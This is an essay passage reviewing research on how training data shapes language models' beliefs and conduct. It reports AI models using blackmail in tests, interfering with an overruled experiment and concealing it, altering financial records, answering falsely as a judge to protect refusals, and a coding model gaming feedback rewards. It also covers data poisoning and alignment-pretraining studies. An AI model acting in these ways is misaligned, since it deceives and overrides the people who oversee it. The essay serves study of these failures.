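A developer could remove this part of the bias by sampling the same number of posts from each account. Other parts would remain, because users also choose which posts to share. *The Rise of Anger* found that angry tweets from voters and members of Congress got around 60% more retweets than tweets with no emotion. If a tenth of all tweets were angry and the rest had no emotion, the angry tweets would get about 15% of retweets.

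*The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks* describes how the pattern of connections between users can also make a rare behaviour look common. In a group of ten people, one might be friends with the other nine, who are not friends with each other. If only that person posts insults, 10% of the group does so, but the other nine see insults from every friend they have. A model that learned from what users see, rather than from a fair sample of users, would likewise overestimate how many people post insults.

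People who use these sites misjudge them. PsyPost's *Americans systematically overestimate how many social media users contribute to harmful online behaviour* reports that participants thought, on average, that 43% of Reddit users posted toxic comments. Brady and colleagues (2023) found that readers also overestimate how outraged people are when they post. They suggest that this may lead readers to believe that expressing outrage is more acceptable in their network than it is. A mistake about a descriptive norm would then lead to a mistake about an injunctive one. A model could also learn the error from its labels, if the annotators who judge how angry a post is overestimate the anger too.

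Even an accurate record of online reactions would be a poor guide to reactions in an office. *Morality in the anthropocene* points out that people feel more outrage at immoral acts they learn about online than at those they witness in person, probably because the online cases are more extreme. Millions of people may hear about a stranger's cruelty to a dog, while only coworkers hear about a colleague who takes the last biscuit. This may be one reason the models in Rai and colleagues' study predicted too much confrontation.

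### Does political slant pass into models?

The evidence so far concerns speeches, entertainment and social media rather than the models trained on them. Political opinion is a useful test of whether a slant in this material reaches the models, because researchers have now measured it in both.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined three families of models whose training data are public. They used two language models to classify large random samples of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most were neutral. In the pretraining data, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. In two sets of post-training data, they were about 4.5 and 6.3 times as common, though only about 2.5% of the documents in those sets were political. The classifier missed more left-leaning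 than right-leaning documents, so the real imbalance may be greater.

The researchers then scored the documents' stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare:

stance = (documents in support − documents opposed) ÷ (documents in support + documents opposed)

If 75 documents support a policy and 25 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. To score the models in a comparable way, the researchers asked them to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides, and collected 2,160 answers to each statement across different wordings. The models' stances correlated with those in their data at .88 on average. For the one model family with data from every stage, the correlation was already above .9 after pretraining.

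These correlations are weaker evidence of cause than they look, because each rests on only eight issues. The pretraining collections also agreed almost perfectly, at .96, so a model would probably have matched another model's data nearly as well as its own. Something else the models share could therefore explain part of the match.

#### An experiment with state media

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data. They first searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or distributed. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with such articles, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

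The researchers then gave copies of Llama 2 13B, an older open model, extra pretraining on Chinese scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar events, or ordinary web text. They asked each version about Chinese politics and compared its answers with the original model's. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was more favourable to the government than the original's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

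Nobody outside the companies can repeat this experiment on a commercial model, but commercial models show signs of the same effect. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions about other subjects. Across 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of their main language, commercial models' answers in that language also tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

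Slant in the training data can therefore change a model's answers, at least when the data are consistent and plentiful. This is a problem for a system meant to learn what people think, even if the opinions are right, because an article that a government orders a hundred newspapers to print looks like a hundred people who agree.

### Can a model keep drama and life apart?

These misrepresentations would matter little if a model kept its sources separate. People can watch a murder mystery every evening without expecting murders in their own lives, and a language model can use context to make a similar distinction. For example, it is likely to continue a dinner scene with a quarrel if the text begins like a screenplay, but not if it begins like a letter to a grandmother.

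Using the source of a text lowers the pretraining penalty described earlier. Suppose that half of the dinners in a collection come from scripts, where 50% include a quarrel, and half from honest diaries, where 2% do. A model that ignores the source does best by always giving a quarrel a probability of 0.26, and its average penalty is 0.57. A model that uses the source can give probabilities of 0.50 for scripts and 0.02 for diaries, which reduces the average penalty to 0.40. Training therefore pushes the model to distinguish scripts from diaries.

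This is a good reply, and it helps explain how models trained on so much drama and outrage can still predict Americans' everyday norms accurately. But it depends on several conditions. First, something in the context must reveal the source. Only 12% of the documents that matched Chinese state media came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, often with little to show who wrote them. Film clips without credits and staged pranks that look real pose the same problem for a model that learns from video.

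Even a marker as clear as language does not separate sources completely. The extra training of Llama in Chinese affected its answers in Chinese most, but it also changed answers in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and to some extent in English. Naming the context in the question does not guarantee separation either, since models underestimated cultural differences even when Eriksson and colleagues named the society.

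The hardest condition to meet is that the data must include an accurate record of ordinary life. The diaries in the example provided one, but real diarists also leave out quiet dinners. A model could distinguish scripts from diaries perfectly and still overestimate how often people quarrel, because it would have learned how often they write about quarrels.

As with Riedl's stories, reports of unexpected events can reveal what is normal. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "I hadn't slept in days", which implies that people normally sleep every day. But such clues do not show whether people quarrel at 2% or 10% of dinners.

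Models have made some use of clues like these. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that early language models partly made up for what text leaves unsaid, but overestimated very rare events. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models were better at telling possible events from impossible ones than likely events from unlikely ones, perhaps because people write so much about the unlikely. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) was more encouraging. It tested models on the typical colours of objects and found that very large models overcame some of the bias that smaller ones had amplified. Today's models are far more capable. But almost every banana is the same colour, while families differ in how often they quarrel, so the frequency of quarrels is harder to learn than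 the colour of a banana.

A direct test would be to ask a model how often families quarrel at dinner in television dramas and how often they do at home, then check both answers against real counts. Correct answers would show that the model can distinguish the two rates, but not which one influences its advice when a user asks what to expect at a first dinner with a partner's parents and doesn't mention television or statistics.

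## How training material shapes a model's own conduct

A distorted record can give a model false beliefs about people, but it may or may not also make the model behave badly. A model has to learn a lot about bad conduct to predict text well. For example, it needs some idea of how blackmailers write to continue a crime novel about blackmail, and it can use the same knowledge to warn a user who has received a suspicious letter.

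After pretraining alone, a model continues a text in the voice of its likely author, such as a preacher for a sermon or a kidnapper for a ransom note. Post-training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default. In situations that post-training did not cover, the model behaves in the ways that pretraining made likely, which researchers call the pretraining prior.

One simplified way to picture this is to treat the model as uncertain about which character it is playing:

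probability of a bad action = sum over characters of (probability of that character × probability that it does the bad thing)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI in some situation has a 30% chance of being a schemer and is otherwise loyal, and that schemers use blackmail 80% of the time and loyal AIs 1%. The model would then use blackmail in about 25% of cases. If further training reduced the chance of a schemer to 5%, blackmail would fall to about 5% of cases. Training could therefore improve a model's conduct without removing the information it has learned about schemers and other bad conduct.

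### Models that read different things about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether text about AI affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI. They compared language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, whose training text differed only in what it contained about AI. One model received ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out discussion of AI, including villains such as HAL 9000, which removed 9.3% of the pretraining data. Two more received ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Some of the documents were science fiction, and others were written as research papers, news articles or lectures.

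The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action in each was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers and users intended. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect spread to new situations.

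The table shows the share of misaligned choices before and after post-training. All the models had the same post-training. Those in the last two rows were trained on the synthetic documents only in a final stage that made up about 1% of pretraining.

| Training text | Matched questions, before | Held-out questions, before | Matched questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
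| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Bad AIs added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Good AIs added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

Documents about good AIs worked much better than filtering, and the improvement carried over to the held-out questions. Most of it also survived post-training.

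One result runs against the hypothesis that bad examples teach bad conduct. After post-training, the model trained on documents about bad AIs throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. But when the same kind of document came only at the end, the model still made misaligned choices 46% of the time after post-training.

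Post-training also made the model trained on good examples slightly worse, from 9% to 13%. The researchers attribute this to their post-training examples, which dealt mainly with harmful requests and toxic language, not with AIs that deceive people or seek power.

### What two-option questions can show

A model choosing at random would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time, so a rate of 45% is little evidence of a tendency towards misconduct. The ordinary model was also the most prone to favouring answers for their position in the list. The researchers asked each question in both orders, so this bias pulls the rate towards 50%. The rise from 45% to 51% is therefore hard to interpret. The rates of 74% and 1% are much better evidence that documents can push a model's choices in either direction.

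The questions also measure a model's answers about what an AI would do, which may differ from what the model does when it has a task and tools. The models were too small to test this realistically. The added documents may also have had a narrow effect, since they hardly changed the models' answers to questions about traits such as openness and extraversion.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. One version of the model received 340 million tokens about good AIs, another received as many about bad AIs, and a third received neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but received no safety training.

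On the two-option questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than before. In most conversation tests, the version trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the version trained on neither. All three had about the same average scores in tests where the model acted as an agent, taking actions through software. On one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on documents about bad AIs did better. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may draw a model's attention to misconduct, which would make good conduct easier to learn later.

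The effect that Tice and colleagues found is therefore real, but it seems to fade as situations become less like those in the documents.

### Why Claude used blackmail in tests

Anthropic had a practical reason to study the pretraining prior. In the email-assistant test described earlier, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), considers three explanations:

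- Post-training for good conduct had accidentally rewarded this behaviour.
- The behaviour was a side effect of training for other abilities.
- Post-training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on its pretraining prior.

Kutasov and colleagues now think the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools, but in the test it could read and send emails on its own.

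In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name other than Claude. Post-training had apparently linked good conduct partly with the character called Claude, and under another name the model behaved more like AIs in its pretraining text. But it also misbehaved fairly often as Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

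The researchers then tried to change the prior directly. They took a model that had only been through pretraining and trained it on fictional stories about AIs that followed Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. The stories did not target blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. After the same brief training on general conversations, this model misbehaved significantly less than one that had not been trained on the stories. In a larger experiment, training on both documents about the constitution and such stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

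Many of the stories described what the AI was thinking as it dealt with criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. This might have helped because a state resembling desperation made blackmail more likely in the experiments with emotion vectors. Kutasov and colleagues did not test this, and they think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

Tice and colleagues also tried training on public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The novels worked much less well than documents about high-stakes decisions, perhaps because most of each story was about plot and scenery, or because a model with 6.9 billion weights could not apply lessons from a story about a river journey to a decision about its successor. Anthropic's stories included more of the AI's reasons, and its models were more capable,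 but nobody has compared the two kinds of story on the same model.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that the improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards. They take this as evidence that post-training was not the source of the problem. However, the experiment used only tasks that train a model to avoid harm, so it is weak evidence about training for other abilities.

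### Correct actions and the reasons for them

Anthropic first tried to stop the blackmail by training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios similar to the tests. The researchers generated thousands of these scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The training reduced the model's average rate of misconduct over three tests only from 22% to 15%. The tests covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, so these figures are not comparable with the fall from 65% to 19%.

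The researchers then improved the answers by giving the assistant extra instructions while it wrote, such as to think carefully about its role and to be open about its uncertainty. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant still did the right thing in every transcript, but now it explained why more often. Training on the best version reduced misconduct to about 3%.

An even more efficient method used conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gave careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests, which had reduced misconduct to about 1%. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer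 to fit the constitution better, the misconduct rate was 19%.

These results are a problem for a system that learns by watching, because a camera records what people do far more often than why they do it. A film of an employee returning a lost wallet shows the correct action, while an advice column about whether to return it also gives the reasons.

Training on scenarios close to a test can also make the test less informative. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in the blackmail test. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, part of that success may be specific to the test.

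### A model that recites rules it no longer follows

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines how firmly a model holds any good values it learns from documents. The study uses an invented world where an AI assigns trading runs to crews. The AI can choose the cheapest crew, or follow a charter that shares out the work by rules such as favouring the crew with the fewest runs that year.

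The researchers trained an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples of the task in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice, so the examples taught the model how to do the task without showing which should take priority. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

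They repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the assistant violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, but its answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the rules and stated a preference for them over profit about as often as before. A developer who only asked this model about its values would not have noticed the change.

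Rules also had a weaker effect without examples, although describing them still helped. In another experiment, the examples illustrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if its training included text about the charter and 19% if it did not. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

Baines and colleagues mostly used this one simple task and usually trained each version only once, and AI companies may have better methods. Their results also fit Anthropic's better than they first appear to, because the later training in Anthropic's experiments supported the values in the documents, whereas 2% of the examples in this study contradicted them. Anthropic has also found that documents explaining a model's rules, followed by examples, reduced misconduct more than examples alone, for every number of examples it tried from 1,250 to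 80,000.

### Did science fiction cause the blackmail?

Many readers learned of this research through headlines such as Leistner's *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*. Anthropic had encouraged this reading with a post on X that traced the blackmail back to online writing about evil AIs that want to preserve themselves. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* also quotes Anthropic's next statement, that post-training at the time was making the behaviour neither worse nor better.

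The experiments support this second statement much better than the first. Kutasov and colleagues added good stories, but did not remove the bad ones and retrain Claude. Their success shows that a model's expectations about AIs affect its conduct, but not where those expectations came from. The model could also have learned blackmail from text about people, since novels and court reports describe many employees who used a secret to save their jobs.

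Tice and colleagues' filtered model comes closest to the missing experiment. Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, but the filter removed news and safety research as well as fiction, and the test covered more than blackmail. Science fiction may well have contributed to Claude's behaviour, but the evidence mainly shows that safety training had left a gap, which Claude's developers could largely close without removing any fiction.

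### Failures that remained in 2026

Models that passed the blackmail test could still misbehave in other situations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in simulated workplaces, usually with 20 runs per model. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. Several other models also interfered, but nearly always told the team.

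In another scenario, the founder of a failed company wanted to keep its investors from finding out about a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In some runs, GPT-5.5 instead warned the investors from the founder's laptop without permission. The researchers also found that some models coached people to disclose confidential information.

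Claude models could misjudge other models' behaviour when told how their answers would be used in training. Researchers showed them transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance, and asked whether the AI had complied. The correct answer was "no". When the prompt said that a "no" would be used to train future models not to refuse such instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly 74% of the time. When a "yes" would be used that way, it answered wrongly 3% of the time.

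Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adapted the scenarios to some of the models, so these numbers can't be used to rank models or estimate how often such failures happen in real use. The failures have little in common with the evil AIs of fiction. The agent altered the records because it was too obedient, and the judge gave false answers to protect conduct it considered right. Removing stories about murderous computers from the training data would probably do little to prevent either failure.

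### Training on short, popular posts

A system with open access to the internet would also read a great deal of social media. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this on four small models that had already been through post-training, by giving them further pretraining on posts from Twitter (now X).

The "junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. For comparison, other copies of the models trained on posts with more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. Every copy then received the same short training in following instructions.

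The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on scales from 0 to 100. The first column is for a copy that was trained to follow instructions but not on any posts.

| Measure | No posts | Long, unpopular posts | Short, popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions answered correctly, with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding the most common words in a long text | 91.8 | 83.7 | 52.3 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
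| Narcissism in a personality test | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Psychopathy in a personality test | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

The comparison posts, which were long and had no likes, also raised the psychopathy score, from 2.2 to 39.7, so about half of the total rise did not depend on the posts being short and popular. The personality scores were also erratic. An equal mixture of both kinds of post gave a psychopathy score of 29.4, lower than either kind alone. Scores on science questions fell much more steadily as the share of junk increased.

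The researchers also sorted posts by content, separating clickbait and exaggerated claims from better writing. By this definition, junk hardly affected the model's risk score for following harmful instructions, which was 84.4 with junk and 83.8 without. Both scores were far above the 61.4 recorded before this training, so further training of either kind had weakened the model's refusals.

The model may have learned mostly to be brief from the short posts. It gave 84% of its wrong answers to science questions without reasoning first. Length alone raised the risk of following harmful instructions from 61.2 to 89.8, while popularity alone raised it from 64.8 to 71.2. But popularity had the larger effect on science questions, so brevity cannot explain all the effects.

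The damage was hard to repair. Even ten times as much training in following instructions, with nearly five times as many tokens as the posts, left the model about 17 points worse than the original on both science questions and harmful instructions. Xing and colleagues describe the work as a pilot study of one platform and a few models. Training only on such posts is also unrealistic for ordinary pretraining, though it is closer to the experience of a continual learner that learns from a social media feed.

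### Why some toxic text can help

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a reason not to remove every unpleasant page before training, even though doing so might seem safest. They trained small models, each with one billion weights, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the total.

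Before any correction, more 4chan generally made a model's writing more toxic. The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, the technique from the emotion experiments, which here shifted the model's activations away from toxicity. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100, as rated by an automatic tool:

| Correction | Clean text only | 10% 4chan |
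|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

After every correction, the model trained on 4chan data was less toxic than the one trained without it. Steering worked best when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data, and toxicity rose again above that share.

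Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. A model represents more concepts than it has separate dimensions for, so their directions overlap. The researchers measure the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

entanglement of i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Each v is a direction of length 1, so the result is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line. Suppose the direction for toxicity overlaps by 0.8 with the one for strong emotion. Removing one unit of toxicity then also removes 0.8 units of strong emotion, and the model might lose its ability to write a heartfelt apology. With an overlap of 0.2, the same correction would do much less damage. In a tiny test model, entanglement fell as the researchers added more examples of a rare pattern.

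In line with this explanation, the 4chan model under weak steering was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, and it was still better at predicting ordinary text. The evidence covers only small models and one kind of bad conduct, and the benefit was slight when the correction method was training on example answers.

These results seem to contradict the brain rot study, but the two experiments differ in the amount and timing of the posts. The 4chan posts made up a tenth of the pretraining material, and the corrections came afterwards. The Twitter posts made up all of an extra stage after the original post-training, with only a little further correction. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that documents about bad AIs did lasting harm when added at the end of pretraining but not when spread throughout it.

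### Filtering or adding good examples

For pretraining, the evidence favours adding good examples over removing bad ones. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples reduced misaligned choices on the matched questions to 9%, compared with 31% for filtering out bad ones. Doing both gave 4% before post-training, but the extra benefit was gone afterwards, when the rate was 16% with both and 13% with good examples alone.

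Filtering also removes knowledge that a socially competent system needs. In Li and colleagues' experiment, models became better at recognising toxic language as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose. A system that had never read an insult might repeat one without realising, or fail to notice that a user was being bullied. Good examples can include bad conduct. Many of the documents that Tice and colleagues added described an AI that considered a misaligned action and rejected it, which teaches a model what the action is and why to avoid it.

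Developers can also rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it, for example by adding context that explains the harm. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared different starting points for a set of measures that included removal and rewriting. Starting after 20% to 60% of pretraining often made models most robust, especially after later, harmless training. But starting at the beginning made it easier to steer a model towards safe answers during use.

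Some filtering still makes sense. Tice and colleagues mention, for instance, detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. Developers also need to be much stricter about the examples they use late in training, because 164 conflicting examples were enough to override 190 million tokens about a charter. Such examples can get in by accident or be planted on purpose, which is called data poisoning.

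Letting a system keep learning from the open internet would reverse this order. Its developers could choose good examples for pretraining and post-training, but the least controlled material would come last, when it seems to do the most harm. A search tool avoids this problem because it does not change the weights.

Most of this research concerns blackmail, sabotage and abuse, not everyday manners. None of these studies tested whether a model that reads thousands of television quarrels becomes more quarrelsome with its users. The results suggest that it need not become so if post-training includes plenty of practice in handling disagreements well and explains why that matters.

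## What watching leaves undecided and what taking part adds

A system could predict everything a family does and still be unable to identify which of those things they are glad to do. An assistant needs to make that distinction because people often do things they don't want to do.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that engineers stop building fixed goals into computers and instead have the computers work out people's goals by observing behaviour, as Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* summarises it. Quanta Magazine (2020) lists his three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Russell counts books, films and news as evidence too, since they mostly show people doing things and other people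 reacting. A machine could learn something about what people value from a story in which a woman sells her ring to pay for her brother's medicine.

The record is biased, as the sections on speeches, drama and social media showed. But a perfect record would still leave a problem.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Russell and Andrew Ng published one of the first papers on it in 2000. Most later methods assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what they want but sometimes slip. For a single choice, the model is:

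probability of action a = exp(β × R(a)) ÷ (sum of exp(β × R) over all actions)

R(a) is the reward the person gets from action a, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at a high β the person almost never picks the worse option.

Take a guest at a dull party who can stay or leave at eleven o'clock. If leaving is worth 0 to him, staying is worth 1 and β is 2, he stays with a probability of e² ÷ (e² + 1), or about 0.88. A system that watches him works in the other direction. It sees him stay at 88 of 100 such parties and looks for values that fit:

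β × (R(stay) − R(leave)) = ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12) ≈ 2

The observations fix only the product of β and the reward. Doubling β and halving the reward leaves the product unchanged, and the guest still prefers to stay. But β = −2 with a reward of −1 for staying also gives 2, and on this reading the guest hates staying but reliably stays anyway. Both readings make the same prediction for every party, so watching more parties would never show which is right. A helpful assistant would pour him another drink if he prefers to stay, but call him a taxi if he hates staying.

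Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. With a suitable planner, any reward is compatible with any behaviour. Their proof assumes that the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more footage cannot help. Whatever the system does, its loss under some compatible reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

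Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. One very short explanation is that the guest wants nothing and just behaves as he does. Another is that he wants, at each moment, exactly what he is doing. A realistic account needs a longer program because it has to describe his boredom, his politeness and his weakness for one more conversation. Reversing that account adds little more than two minus signs to the program. This part of the argument is less strict than the rest, since program length depends on the programming language.

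### Assumptions, statements and corrections

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the system needs "normative assumptions", which it cannot get from observation alone. The simplest is that β is positive, meaning that people tend to act to get what they want. This rules out the explanation that the guest reliably does what he hates, which nobody seriously believed.

People make the same mistake again and again, but noisy rationality treats mistakes as random. Suppose the guest always means to leave at eleven and always gets drawn into another conversation. A system that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that he loves late nights. Some researchers have built particular biases into the model, such as giving too much weight to the next few minutes, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. This works only for biases that somebody has thought of.

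More watching does resolve other ambiguities. For example, a guest who stays for the host's sake will probably leave once the host goes to bed, while one who is enjoying himself may not. But an observer cannot tell whether a stable habit is a preference or a failing without making an assumption.

The guest may also say what he wants, but his remarks can conflict. He tells the host it was a lovely evening, then tells his partner on the way home that he thought the party would never end. To use either remark as evidence of what he wants, the system needs an assumption about when people are candid. The formal model treats talking as another action, so the data would also fit a person who always says the opposite of what he wants.

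Text is especially useful here because people constantly explain one another's behaviour. "He only stayed to be polite" contains an assumption about how wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree on who is being irrational, so they must share such assumptions. A language model that learns to predict these remarks probably picks up the assumptions without anyone writing them down. The theorem still holds, since the assumptions come from people, but this may be the best practical answer to it.

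A system that takes part can also learn from being corrected. If it offers to call a taxi and the guest says "Not yet", it learns about a case it was about to get wrong. Russell's second principle matters here because a machine that is unsure what people want has reason to ask them and to let them stop it.

But a system trained on people's reactions may learn to avoid bad reactions without behaving better. Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses. According to a summary by daily.dev, users kept more of its edits after this training (up 2.28%) and sent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups (down 3.13%). However, Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by producing broken commands, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. A household assistant could similarly avoid complaints by asking permission for everything.

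### Delphi and the limits of approval

Even if a system correctly learned what people want and what they approve of, it would not follow that the system ought to do what they approve of. The philosopher David Hume argued that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a further premise, and Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of his point.

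*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, a language model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle trained on about 1.7 million human judgments of everyday situations. Delphi could then judge new situations, and it often took account of context. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong.

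When the researchers put Delphi online, users soon found wordings that made it give bad answers, such as adding that an atrocity would make everybody happy. Better training can fix such errors. The more serious criticism was that even a flawless Delphi would only reflect what its annotators, mostly Americans, approved of, while presenting this as a verdict on right and wrong. An accurate model of American opinion in the 1950s would have shown that most people disapproved of marriage between black and white people. That was the injunctive norm, but anyone who took it as moral guidance would have done harm.

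Delphi's makers replied that it was a research prototype that described people's judgments and that nobody should use it for moral advice. They also argued that AI systems already affect people's lives and need some grasp of human norms. Both points are reasonable, and later evidence on norm prediction supports the view that AI systems can gain such a grasp. But the reply depends on a person reading the description and deciding what to do with it. An assistant that acts on its own predictions does so without that person's review, so its developers have to decide when it should follow majority approval. They can't get that decision from the record, though the record includes many of the arguments that changed people's minds about marriage.

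### The comparison with raising a child

Children learn manners without a rulebook, but they do much more than watch. Turing's child machine was an early attempt to copy the way they learn.

A baby is born with dispositions that evolution has shaped. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* that toddlers are very sensitive to what a speaker is attending to, and that those who are more sensitive to social cues tend to learn words faster. A toddler who hears "dog" and follows her father's gaze to the animal knows at once what the word refers to, while a system without this disposition has to work it out from many examples. A pretrained language model starts with a different advantage, because it has already absorbed the writing of millions of adults.

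Children also get things wrong in front of people who correct them. A boy who takes a biscuit from the good plate and hears "Those are for the guests" learns what he did wrong and why. A camera in a house of well-behaved adults might never record that correction, because none of them would take the biscuit. Reasons seem to help models too, since Kutasov and colleagues found that examples with better explanations reduced Claude's misconduct far more than examples of correct actions alone.

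Taking part also has consequences. A girl who breaks a promise may lose a friend for a week, and she has to live through that week. Training can imitate part of this with a negative reward. But when an assistant reveals a secret at breakfast, the family has to live with the result, and if the assistant's weights are frozen and nobody makes a note of the mistake, it may do the same tomorrow. The contrast is not absolute, because children also learn to avoid consequences, for example by hiding a broken vase, much as Composer learned to avoid its negative rewards.

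An AI that takes part can learn what people expect of a machine, which it could not learn just by watching people. People don't expect a smart speaker to stay at a party out of politeness, but they may mind if it joins a conversation that a human guest would be welcome to join. The record of human life contains few examples of these norms because the machines are new, and people may only discover what they expect when a machine annoys them.

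### Learning from a child's head camera

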